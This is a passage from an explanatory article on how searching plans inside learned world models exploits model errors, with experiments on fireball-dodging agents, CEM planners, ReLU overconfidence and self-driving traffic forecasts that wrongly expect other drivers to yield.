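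Yet each number has moved by only 1.4 of its own standard deviations, so checking the controls one at a time would reveal nothing unusual. Real searches usually move less far, because ĉ stops falling at some point and small batches narrow the spread faster.

### The agent that cheated its learned game

When a policy learns inside a model, the search runs over many simulated episodes, and each episode can move the search further from the recordings. In a well-known early example, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, with a program choosing the player's moves at random. They trained a world model on the recordings and then trained an agent entirely inside that model. The agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. An evolutionary search tried 64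 versions of the agent's controller at a time, scored each on 16 simulated games, and used the scores to generate the next 64.

In early experiments, the agent found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing in some games. If a fireball began to form, the agent could move in a way that made it vanish. These movements do not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually reach states far from the training distribution, where the model is wrong. The agent also received the world model's internal memory as an input, which made the model easier to manipulate.

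They countered this by raising the model's temperature, a setting that controls how widely the simulation samples from the model's probability distribution for the next frame. A higher temperature makes the simulation more random, so a trick that depends on one precise chain of simulated events works less often.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
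| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agent trained at the lowest temperature did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. Exploitation only partly explains that result, because at that temperature the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Too much randomness also hurt, since it made the simulated game too hard to learn from. Finding the best temperature required scores from the real game, and a carmaker trains in a model partly to avoid that kind of trial and error.

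### Familiar actions in unfamiliar combinations

A plan can be unfamiliar even if every action in it is common. With only three choices at each step (brake, hold speed or accelerate), there are 3^40 possible 40-step plans, or about 12 billion billion, whereas Waymo's predictor learned from 541 million examples. Most of those plans are too jerky for any sensible planner to choose, and a network can often forecast the outcome of a plan it wasn't trained on. The danger arises when the outcome depends on how familiar elements combine. For example, recordings contain many slight left turns and many parked lorries, but very few drivers steering into parked lorries.

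*ReSim* (2025) reports that a world model trained only on careful human driving hallucinates when given an action that a careful driver would not take in that state. The futures it generates are consistently safe but inaccurate.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two published models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam scenes of real accidents, with forecasts starting between 2.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received the first image and the path the car then took. The models often generated a future without a collision. The paper attributes this to the training recordings, in which dangerous situations nearly always end well because drivers resolve most conflicts before they become crashes. The team's own model, which trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, anticipated collisions better. This supports the explanation, although the team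 also changed the training objective to give more weight to other road users.

This kind of error is especially harmful for planning because it makes dangerous plans in particular look better than they are. The errors therefore don't scatter around zero, as they do in the simplest version of the optimizer's curse. They change the ranking of plans, so a planner could choose a dangerous one even if it compared only two.

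### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of classifiers becomes more confident, not less, far from the data. A ReLU network is built from units that output max(0, t), which makes the whole network piecewise linear. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input. A classifier then turns its scores f₁, …, f_K into probabilities with the softmax function:

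p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

The proof takes almost any input x and multiplies it by a growing factor α. Since there are finitely many regions and each is convex, αx eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, every score follows a straight line. The lines have different slopes, so the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit, and the probability of the top class approaches 1. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent confidence, a gap of 5 gives 99.3 per cent and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 per cent. The network reaches this confidence even without any data in the region, because the scores keep following the same lines.

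The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit. A car's steering and acceleration are limited, so the theorem does not directly cover plans. It also does not cover the attention layers in transformers, a type of network common among current forecasters.

Experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network classified them with 99.9 per cent confidence. For networks trained on four image collections, the median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 to 28. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, confidence stayed above 95 per cent for at least 98.7 per cent of the images.

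Hein and colleagues also searched for inputs that produce high confidence, which is closer to what a planner does. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of only 46 per cent on noise images. Searching near each one for the image that gave the highest confidence raised the average to 100 per cent, so for this network the high confidence came from the search rather than from unfamiliarity alone. By contrast, they proved that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near the training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

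In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced similar "fooling images" without using derivatives. Their evolutionary search kept the images that scored the highest confidence for each class, altered them at random and repeated the process, much as CEM does with plans. In fewer than 50 generations, a digit classifier was 99.99 per cent confident that images resembling static were digits.

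A network trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool pixel by pixel, and its median confidence reached only 22 per cent after 20,000 generations. When the search could produce only regular patterns, such as repeated shapes, the median reached 88 per cent after 5,000. These images were still unrecognisable, though many had a feature that distinguishes the class the network chose, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Since restricting the search to orderly images made it more effective, requiring a car's plans to be smooth may also fail to keep a search away from plans that the model predicts badly. Some images also fooled a second network with a different design, so remedies that compare several networks may miss errors the networks share.

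### What a predicted probability measures

A traffic forecaster learns to output probabilities and spreads in the same way it learns to output positions, so they don't necessarily show how much the network knows. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) describes a common design in which the last part of the network outputs several possible paths, called modes, along with their probabilities and variances. Training adjusts all of these outputs to make the recorded path more probable.

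For a single position y, with predicted mean μ and variance σ², training minimises the average of

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the best variance for a given kind of input is the average of (y − μ)² over the examples. The variance should be large if drivers in similar scenes ended up in widely different places, and small if they all did the same thing. It reflects chance variation and any systematic error in the predicted mean, and its best value does not depend on how many examples there were.

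The same holds for mode probabilities. If the van braked in every recorded merge of a certain kind, the training objective favours a 100 per cent chance of braking, whether there were three such merges or three million. A statistician who began by treating every braking rate as equally likely would put the chance at 80 per cent after three merges and close to 100 per cent after three million. A real network shares its weights across all kinds of scenes and may not fit three examples exactly, but the objective doesn't reward it for being less certain when examples are few. The objective doesn't constrain the variance or the probabilities on inputs unlike any in the data, so they are whatever the trained weights happen to produce.

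Several newer designs add a separate estimate of model uncertainty. *SPARC* (2026), which forecasts human body movements, does this by multiplying the predicted variance by an additional scale. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of Gaussian process, a statistical model in which uncertainty can grow with distance from the training data.

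*Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) has the network output a positive number for each mode. The ratio between these numbers gives the probabilities, and their size indicates how certain the probabilities are. Values of 97 and 3 give the van a 97 per cent chance of braking, and so do 0.97 and 0.03, but the second pair expresses much less certainty. Because these numbers also come from a trained network, they too could be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

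### Current forecasters on unfamiliar traffic

If a forecaster is well calibrated, events it gives a 90 per cent chance happen 90 per cent of the time. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* concludes that current systems often overstate their uncertainty in familiar scenes and understate it in new or complex ones, and that researchers have studied calibration much less than other aspects of uncertainty. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) trained a recent pedestrian forecaster on three sets of recordings and tested it on a fourth. The forecaster's calibration errors were generally higher than when its training data included the test location.

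*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested four widely used forecasters on about 45,000 driving scenes from Waymo's public dataset. It held out 15 per cent of the scenes from training, those with the most irrelevant road users, the greatest safety relevance or the most distinctive road layouts. Each forecaster proposed six paths. The error in the final position of the closest path was 8 to 37 per cent higher on the held-out scenes than on familiar ones. When the held-out scenes were chosen at random, the error differed by about 1 per cent.

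Navarro and colleagues also report a version of this error with an added penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the closest path, so the difference between the two scores is the average penalty. Wayformer had the smallest position errors on the held-out scenes. Its average penalty rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on the scenes with many irrelevant road users, so it tended to give the closest path a lower probability there. This alone does not show overconfidence, because spreading probability more evenly would also raise the penalty. AutoBot, another forecaster, had an average penalty of about 0.694 in every test, familiar or not. Giving six paths equal probability produces a penalty of (5/6)², or about 0.694, so AutoBot's probabilities seem to have carried no information about which path was right.

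De Vita and colleagues tested whether a score computed by the forecasting system can identify unfamiliar scenes. Their test data included cities absent from training, as well as rain, sleet and snow. They measured how often a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene received a higher score than a familiar one, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The results for five earlier scores ranged from 50.9 to 56.8 per cent, and their own score, based on derivatives inside the network, reached 71.0 per cent. A new city is not necessarily harder to forecast, so the low figures do not prove that the forecasts were overconfident. But a planner relying on any of the five earlier scores would have had little warning that its surroundings were unfamiliar. The test also used recorded scenes and did not include inputs found by searching, which pushed confidence to 100 per cent in Hein and colleagues' experiments.

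## An experiment in which longer planning made plans worse

If longer searches find larger errors, more planning should eventually make plans worse. Tian and colleagues tested this with the cross-entropy method. After each round, they took the plan the method would have returned if stopped there and carried it out in a simulator.

### The set-up

The experiments used world models that other groups had trained and released. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main one, which builds on an existing image network that turns a camera image into a long list of numbers, called features. The world model predicts how these features will change as the agent acts. The goal is given as an image. The predicted cost ĉ is the distance between the features forecast for the end of the plan and those of the goal image. The true cost c is the same distance, but uses the features of the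 image the simulator produces after running the plan.

In the main task, Wall, a dot has to get from one room to another through a door. TwoRoom is similar, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube to a target. TwoRoom and Cube used LeWM, a world model that learns its own image features. The experiment used 148 pairs of start and goal on Wall and 200 on each of the other tasks. None of the three tasks contains anything like another driver.

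Each plan had 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the models forecast one state per block. CEM drew 300 plans per round for 30 rounds, keeping the best 30 each time. It returned its final mean as the plan rather than the best-scoring sample.

### Success and predicted cost

On Wall, the success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 rounds and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost reached its minimum early and then rose. The other two tasks showed the same divergence, but success fell much less, from 68 to 64 per cent on Cube and from 80 to 77 per cent on TwoRoom.

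Tian and colleagues also executed 50 of the candidate plans from single rounds on Wall to see how much of the difference in their predicted costs was real. At round 10, on average 85 per cent of the predicted difference between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44 per cent did. The shrinkage formula predicts this fall when the remaining candidates become more alike.

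Unlike adding rounds, drawing 900 plans per round instead of 300 slightly raised success on Wall, to 45 per cent. This fits the idea that repeated refitting lowers success by carrying the search away from familiar plans. The evidence is weak, though, because on Cube the larger batches lowered success from 64 to 59 per cent and the extra rounds made no difference.

Gradient-based planning can show the same pattern. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tracked such a planner at 720 points in a maze that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross. The real distance to the current subgoal, measured in image features, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first ten optimisation steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and rose to 23.4 after 90, although the predicted distance kept falling. The gap between the real and predicted distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

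Whether a larger search helps depends on the task and the model. Jia and colleagues gave CEM four times as many samples and compared the change in predicted cost with the change in real cost. On the block-pushing task PushT, the rank correlation between the two changes was 0.51 for one model and 0.24 for another. The first model's successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96, and the second's rose from 68 to 70. On the robot-arm tasks of Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks for each model, but the correlations were −0.10 and −0.02. One model solved two fewer tasks, and the other solved seven more, a gain that could be due to chance.

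### The adversarial rate

A success rate at the end of the search does not separate problems that the planner never solved from those it solved and then lost. Tian and colleagues therefore define the adversarial rate:

adversarial rate = (problems that the plan from some round solves but the final plan fails) / (problems that the plan from some round solves)

With DINO-WM on Wall, CEM found a working plan at some round for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those (52 per cent). In all 61 problems where the team could compare the two plans' predicted costs, the failing plan had the lower one, which led CEM to replace the working plan with it.

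The rate relies on hindsight, however. The best round solved only 56 per cent of the 148 problems, or about 83, so no single stopping point would have solved all 122. A planner whose plans merely fluctuated between success and failure would also have a rate above zero. The fall from 56 to 39 per cent, or about 25 problems, is a more cautious measure of the harm from searching too long.

The team measured the rate for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used a third released model, JEPA-WM, and some used MPPI (model predictive path integral control), a sampling method similar to CEM that gives more weight to plans with a low predicted cost when it updates its average. The rates ranged from 0 to 68 per cent. Seven combinations, which included both planners and all three models, had rates of 14 per cent or more. The other six had rates of 8 per cent or less.

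### Why the forecasts gave no warning

An obvious safeguard would be to detect failing plans before executing them. For problems that CEM had already solved, the team tested whether various scores could distinguish later plans that still worked from those that failed. They used the same measure that De Vita and colleagues used for unfamiliar scenes, on which guessing achieves 50 per cent.

The predicted cost scored 51 per cent on Wall and 55 per cent on Cube. The distance from the last forecast state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing on both tasks (47 and 46 per cent). The best of several other novelty scores reached 56 and 63 per cent. All of these scores use only the model's forecast, and CEM has already selected plans whose forecasts end near the goal. The forecast end state was as close to the training data as a real image would be for all but one of the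 failing plans on Wall and for 95 per cent of those on Cube. An ordinary novelty detector looks for unusual states, so it would miss most of these wrong forecasts.

In their maze, Liu and colleagues similarly found that the world model's rankings were less informative for plans produced by long searches. When the model ranked eight recorded action sequences, it picked the one that actually ended closest to the subgoal 27 per cent of the time. When it ranked the results of eight long gradient searches, it picked the best one 12 per cent of the time, about the same as the 12.5 per cent expected from random choice.

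On Wall, the planned actions were a slightly better sign of failure than the forecasts. Many failing plans there contained actions larger than any in the training data. The share of such actions separated failing from working plans 63 per cent of the time on Wall, but only 56 per cent of the time on Cube.

Limiting every action to the range of the training data helped only in part. On Wall, this clipping lowered the adversarial rate from 52 to 37 per cent and raised success from 39 to 52 per cent. On TwoRoom, it lowered the rate from 7 to 1 per cent, but success also fell, from 77 to 70 per cent. On Cube, where only 3 per cent of the actions had been out of range, the rate stayed at 16 per cent and success fell by three percentage points. The failing plans on Cube combined permitted actions into sequences that the model predicted badly, and limits on single actions cannot exclude such sequences.

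### The wrong positions in the Wall data

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a fault in the released recordings. One unit of action moves the dot two units in the images but only one unit in the recorded positions. DINO-WM forecasts both image features and position, and it learned both rates. It therefore predicts only half the actual change in position, and CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Jia and colleagues also had to account for the doubled movement when they wrote routes for the dot by hand.

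The model's validation loss, its average error on held-out recordings, looked normal. Held-out recordings from the same source contain the same wrong positions, so a model that reproduces them scores well.

Further training on corrected positions lowered the adversarial rate from 52 to 5 per cent and raised the success rate from 39 to 82 per cent. These corrections came from the simulator, but positions read from the images worked just as well, with an adversarial rate of 3 per cent and a success rate of 85 per cent. Extra training alone did little. On 50 of the problems, the success rate was 42 per cent after more training on the original positions and 84 per cent after training on the corrected ones.

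So the most striking result in the study comes largely from one data error, and a planner with a clean version of the same model would have shown little exploitation on Wall. The 52 per cent rate is therefore a poor estimate for other systems. The result also shows that a search can find and use a fault that the standard check on a predictor does not reveal. The team did not trace the causes on the other tasks, where the rate reached 47 per cent for Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints.

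Lowering the validation loss did not reduce the adversarial rate on TwoRoom either. Recomputing some stored statistics inside LeWM cut its loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose from 7 to 10 per cent.

### Reading the actions back from the forecast

The team's proposed remedy, the round-trip check, compares each plan with its own forecast. A second, small network, known as an inverse-dynamics model, learns from real recordings to infer which action led from one state to the next. The planner then applies this network to the forecast states. If the inferred actions don't match those in the plan, the forecast is inconsistent with the plan and deserves less trust.

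In *ACID*, Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) had already added such a comparison, made one action at a time, to the planning objective, and reported better planning across four world models and six tasks. Tian and colleagues changed what the network infers, because their world models forecast only one state for every five actions.

Suppose a block moves the dot two units to the right by the sum of its actions. The actions could be 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 or 0.4 five times over, and the states before and after the block would be the same. Nothing in those two states reveals which sequence occurred, so the best a network can do is to infer the average, 0.4 each time. For a block a of k actions and an inferred block g, the squared mismatch splits exactly into two parts:

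‖g − a‖² = (1/k) × ‖sum(g) − sum(a)‖² + ‖g′ − a′‖²

Here g′ and a′ are the deviations of the single actions from their block's mean. In the example, the sums agree, so the first part is zero. The second part is 1.6² + 4 × 0.4² = 3.2, which penalises the uneven plan even though the forecast is correct. The round-trip check therefore compares only the sums. On TwoRoom, a network explained 96 per cent of the variation in the sums but did no better on single actions than always guessing their mean. A network with more than twenty times as many parameters barely improved on that.

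For a plan with H blocks and forecast states ẑ, the mismatch is

r(a) = (1/H) × Σ ‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − sum(a_t)‖²

and the planner minimises

ĉ(a) + β × (σ(ĉ) / σ(r)) × r(a)

The two σ terms are the standard deviations of ĉ and r over the plans in the current round. They put the penalty on the same scale as the predicted cost, so only the weight β needs tuning. The check only has to reverse the order of two plans when the model ranks them wrongly, so it can help without reliably recognising failing plans. For example, if a failing plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a mismatch of 0.5, and a working plan has 0.3 and 0.1, any total weight on r above 0.5 gives the working plan the lower combined score.

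With the check, the final plan succeeded on 76 per cent of the Wall problems instead of 39, and the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 10 per cent. This success rate is close to the 82 per cent of the model with corrected positions, although the check used no corrected data. The check added 0.2 per cent to the planning time on Wall and 3.1 per cent on Cube. The table gives the results for all 13 combinations. For MPPI, the adversarial rate is measured on its average plan and success on a plan it samples at the end, as in the released version.

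| Task | World model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
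| PushT | LeWM | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check brought no significant gain in the six combinations with low rates, and in five of them success was lower with it. The team recommends not adding the check to those planners. The gain was also small on Reacher, where the actions are joint torques, whose effects do not simply add up over a block.

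Other remedies did less well on Wall. Stopping the search at the best round gave 56 per cent. Comparing single actions, as ACID does, gave 64 per cent, though the team tested this with its own network, not the complete ACID method. Penalising plans on which five predictors disagreed gave 61 per cent. The five may all have learned from the same wrong positions and so tended to agree on the error that CEM was exploiting, which could explain why this ensemble did not do better.

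The check slows exploitation but does not stop it. With the check, the success rate on Wall fell from 76 to 65 per cent when the search ran for 60 rounds instead of 30. This may be because the penalty also comes from a learned network, so a long search can find plans on which that network is wrong.

The check has a more basic limit for driving, because it only tests whether the agent's forecast movement fits the agent's own actions. In the merge in front of the van, the car's forecast path may fit its steering and acceleration perfectly even if the forecast that the van will brake is wrong. An inverse-dynamics network that infers the car's controls from its movement would then detect no mismatch.

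### What replanning recovers

In all the results above, the agent executed one plan to its end. Replanning gives the agent a chance to recover, and it raised CEM's success from 64 to 70 per cent on Cube and from 77 to 85 per cent on TwoRoom. On Wall, success was 88 per cent after a second plan, compared with 39 per cent for a single long search.

Replanning accounts for only part of that last figure, because the standard procedure for Wall also stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorate. With this shorter search, the first plan alone solved 54 per cent of the problems, so about 15 points of the improvement came from the shorter search and 34 from the second plan. With the round-trip check, the first plan solved 66 per cent and the two together 89 per cent. A benchmark that reports only final success would show almost no difference between the planners with and without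 the check, although the one without it needed a second attempt more often. The dot can try again because it loses only time when its first plan fails, but a car that has merged into an occupied gap may not get a second attempt.

On Cube, replanning solved less of the problem. Adding the check raised success from 70 per cent with replanning alone to 81 per cent.

More frequent replanning can reduce success. In *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026), standard CEM had an average success rate of 61.5 per cent with the default interval between plans. Replanning after every block of actions, with a fixed planning budget, lowered it to 40.5 per cent. Boney and colleagues had suggested that replanning can worsen exploitation when each search starts from the last solution. That can't be the whole explanation, because starting each search from scratch lowered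 success further, to 34.0 per cent.

The cause may also lie in the scoring rule rather than in the model. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, point out that a planner often scores the state at the end of its full horizon but executes only the first part of the plan, so it never carries the plan through to the state it scored. Scoring the forecast at the end of the executed part repaired planning on PushT and TwoRoom. Some failures under replanning that look like model errors may therefore have a different cause.

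### The view that CEM resists model error

Before these results, researchers tended to regard CEM as fairly safe. Agrawal and colleagues wrote that it "appears more robust to model error" than gradient-based planning, and found almost no gap between its predicted and true costs. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), who developed JEPA-WM, compared four optimisers in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* and recommended CEM for both simulated navigation and real robot arms.

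The measurements are compatible, because Agrawal and colleagues took theirs on 50 trajectories in PointMaze, another navigation task, where Tian and colleagues also found an adversarial rate of 0 per cent. CEM may well be more robust than the alternatives. In the four cases where the later study ran CEM and MPPI on the same model and task, CEM's rate was never higher than MPPI's. But that study did not include gradient-based planners, and a rate of 52 per cent rules out any general claim that sampling protects a planner.

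Jia and colleagues' results on Wall itself are harder to reconcile. They also ran CEM with DINO-WM, and attributed most of its failures to search error rather than ranking error. CEM failed on 25 of their 64 problems. In 19 of those, a hand-written route through the door had a lower predicted cost than any plan in CEM's final batch, so the model would have ranked a working plan above the others if the search had found it.

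Both accounts can be true of the same search. CEM can replace a working plan with a failing one because the model scores the failing one better, and still miss a third plan that works and scores better than both. The two studies also used different settings. Jia and colleagues planned six blocks ahead instead of five and refitted to the best 10 plans instead of the best 30. They compared the hand-written route only with the last batch because they had not recorded the earlier batches on Wall.

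The same team also tested whether low exploitation on a task is due to the planner or to the model. They ran CEM on the same 32 PushT problems while storing the numbers in DINO-WM's predictor with less and less precision. At full precision, CEM chose a plan that failed on 6 per cent of the problems even though the model scored it at least as well as a known solution. This figure rose to 38 per cent at 6 bits, 59 per cent at 5 bits and 91 per cent at 4 bits. JEPA-WM was less affected, with 9 per cent at 5 bits and 25 per cent at 4 bits, but both models reached 100 per cent at 3 bits.

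## How a planner comes to expect other drivers to give way

On Wall, the search exploited an error in the recordings. But even a traffic forecaster that fits correct recordings well can mislead a planner. This happens when the planner treats the car's own plan as evidence about what other drivers intend, or when it picks the most favourable reaction together with the plan, as though the car controlled both. In either case, the chosen plan relies on other drivers giving way more often than they would.

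### The plan as evidence

In the earlier example of merging in front of the van, the human drivers in the recordings watched for signs that the van was making room, such as a slight slowdown or a flash of the headlights. They mostly waited to merge until they saw one. A recorded merge is therefore evidence that the van was already yielding.

Suppose 30 per cent of van drivers make room before anyone moves over. Drivers who want to merge do so 80 per cent of the time when the van is making room, and 1 per cent when it is not. In 1,000 encounters, drivers will merge 240 times in front of a van that is making room and 7 times in front of one that isn't. The van made room in 97 per cent of the recorded merges, so a network that fits the recordings perfectly will forecast a 97 per cent chance that the van makes room, given a merge.

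A self-driving car whose planner chooses to merge without any sign from the van may encounter any van driver, and only 30 per cent of them make room on their own. Some of the others would brake once they saw the car coming across, so the true share is higher, but the model's 97 per cent does not measure that response. Suppose the planner assigns a merge a penalty of 2 if the van makes room and 100 if it does not. The predicted average penalty is then about 4.8, so the planner chooses merging over stopping, which has a penalty of 6. If none of the other van drivers brake, the true average penalty for merging is about 71.

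Let h be the van driver's intention and y the van's movement. The two probabilities are then

p(y | a) = Σ_h p(y | h, a) × p(h | a)

p(y | do(a)) = Σ_h p(y | h, a) × p(h)

The notation do(a) comes from the theory of causality and means that someone sets a from outside instead of observing it. The lines differ only in the last factor. In the first line, the probability of each intention depends on the plan, because the recorded drivers chose their plans partly by reading others' intentions. A planner is about to set a itself, so it needs the second line, in which that probability does not depend on the plan.

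In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) call the first kind of forecast conditional and the second interventional. They argue that researchers who gave prediction models the ego vehicle's future path had been training and scoring them on conditional forecasts, and that these forecasts are risky for a planner to use.

### Two cars approaching the same point

Tang and colleagues demonstrate the difference in a simulation. A human-driven car at 8 m/s and a robot car at 5 m/s approach the point where their paths cross, each from 15 m away. Normally, both follow the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to whatever it must stop for. The simulation adds some random variation. Every 0.2 seconds, it gives the right of way to the car that would reach the crossing point sooner at its current speed,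 and the other car aims to stop there.

At the start, the human would need 1.9 seconds to reach the point and the robot 3.0, so the robot should yield. Instead, it accelerates at 5 m/s² to 10 m/s and reaches the point after 1.75 seconds. A human who stayed at 8 m/s would arrive 0.125 seconds later, when the robot was only 1.25 m past the point. That human would also have the right of way for about the first 0.75 seconds, so they would have no reason to slow down until then.

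The conditional forecast covers the cases in which both cars follow the driver model and the robot happens to take exactly this path. A robot following the model would accelerate like this mostly when the human had already slowed down by chance, so in the conditional forecast the human always yields and the cars never collide.

Tang and colleagues then made the robot follow the path whatever the human did, and simulated the result 10,000 times. The human did not always yield, and the cars could collide. When the human did yield, they started braking much later than forecast. The conditional forecast describes a driver who knows the robot's plan in advance, but a real driver sees only what the robot has done so far.

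### A test for hints from the future

Drivers can't react to something a self-driving vehicle has not yet done, so the later part of the vehicle's plan should not change an interventional forecaster's predictions for the first few seconds. Tang and colleagues tested whether this holds for Trajectron++, a forecaster that takes the vehicle's future path as an input, using nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving recordings. They split each six-second path into three two-second segments and measured how much each segment improved the forecast of other road users' movements in the first two seconds.

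The measure was the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. For each segment, it compares the forecast's accuracy with and without that segment, for every combination of the other two. The comparison has a weight of one third when both other segments are missing, one sixth for each case where only one is missing, and one third when both are present. The team replaced each missing segment with paths sampled from a version of Trajectron++ that did not receive the ego vehicle's future path.

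For the error in final position, the first segment had a value of 0.033, the second 0.012 and the third 0.011. Across three accuracy measures, the second and third segments together accounted for 37 to 41 per cent of the total benefit, although neither could have influenced anyone in the first two seconds.

The network's design caused this. One part of Trajectron++ summarizes the whole path, and that summary helps select the general course of the forecast before its first step. When the team blocked that connection, the values for the later segments fell to almost zero, but the first segment still helped.

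The averages are small, but the values vary widely between examples, with standard deviations about seven times the averages for the later segments. This suggests that most scenes contain hardly any hint and a few contain a strong one. Tang and colleagues expect the harm to show only in highly interactive situations, which make up a small share of traffic, so even road testing could easily miss it.

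### Why accuracy scores favour the faulty forecaster

The drivers in the test recordings chose when to merge in the same way as those in the training recordings, so the hint improves forecasts on the test recordings too. Compared with a version that did not receive the ego vehicle's path, the original Trajectron++ improved the likelihood score by 13.4 per cent, and the version with the blocked connection improved it by 4.8 per cent. Position errors were almost the same for both. Likelihood is the score that depends on the predicted probabilities, which a planner needs to weigh a merge, but a developer choosing by likelihood would pick the original, faulty network.

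Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) at Waymo found the same pattern in another forecaster, *MotionLM*. They compared two ways of giving the network one vehicle's future path. An accuracy score called soft mAP improved by 3.7 per cent when the network could use only the path up to each moment it was forecasting, and by 8.2 per cent when it could use the whole path from the start. Some of the 10 per cent reduction in error that Tolstaya and colleagues obtained by conditioning on a recorded path may also have come from hints in the later part of that path.

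Tang and colleagues propose that benchmarks compare accuracy only among forecasters whose later segments have Shapley values below a small threshold. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, benchmarks typically score forecasts made without any plan for the ego vehicle.

Standard scores can also miss this kind of optimism in models that generate video. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* compared Vista and GEM with its own model, which had also learned from accident videos. On routine driving, the video quality of Vista and GEM was close to that of the paper's model. When the generated video began half a second before a real crash, however, Vista produced the collision in 9 per cent of scenes and GEM in 12 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the paper's model. In the videos without a collision, the ego vehicle often left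 the path given to the model as input, for instance by stopping. In others, the second vehicle accelerated away, kept pace so that the gap never closed, or vanished.

The team then tested how this affects the choice of action. A safety operator drove a research van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart. At moments taken from six such trials, the team used each world model's forecasts to choose between driving on and braking. After the dummy had begun to cross, Vista's forecasts led to braking in only 9 of 30 decisions, while forecasts from the team's model led to braking every time. Before the crossing, the team's model led to braking too early in 3 of 30 decisions, and Vista led to no mistakes.

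The lack of crashes in Vista's training data is one possible explanation. Another is that the plan to keep going led Vista to predict a clear road, since drivers in routine recordings keep going mainly when the road ahead is clear. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Forecasting one step at a time

MotionLM's design removes the hints that come from later in the plan. For every half-second of the forecast, the network picks each road user's next small movement from 169 options, using only the movements up to that point. To forecast reactions to a plan, the program fixes the ego vehicle's movements and lets the network choose everyone else's. In symbols, the forecast is

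Π_t p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, a_1, …, a_{t−1})

whereas a network like the original Trajectron++ uses the whole of a at every step. The half-second step is also realistic, since, as Seff and colleagues note, unimpaired drivers need at least that long to come off the accelerator when a car ahead brakes. The predictor in INTERACT, which Distelzweig and colleagues adapted from a traffic model called SMART, works step by step in a similar way.

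Even with this ordering, the start of a merge can still hint at what the van will do. Suppose van drivers sometimes flash their headlights to let a car in, but the recordings don't capture the flash. Drivers who see it begin to move over, so in the data the first half-second of a merge is evidence of a flash. A step-by-step network learns that vans yield to cars that have started to merge, and it applies this even to a self-driving car that started without a flash. Seff and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of an intervention cannot in general be determined from recordings alone when some causes are unobserved.

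Tang and colleagues likewise call correct ordering in time only a basic requirement. They also recommend a detector for out-of-distribution plans, because a planner may query the prediction model with any plan, including ones that no recorded driver tried.

### Choosing the luck as well as the action

Even a correct interventional forecast can lead to a bad decision if the planner uses it wrongly. Suppose the forecast correctly gives a 30 per cent chance that the van brakes. The planner should weigh both outcomes by their probabilities. Some planners instead search through sequences of both the car's actions and the other drivers' movements, and keep the one with the best score. Here, that sequence is a merge in which the van brakes, even though the van probably will not brake.

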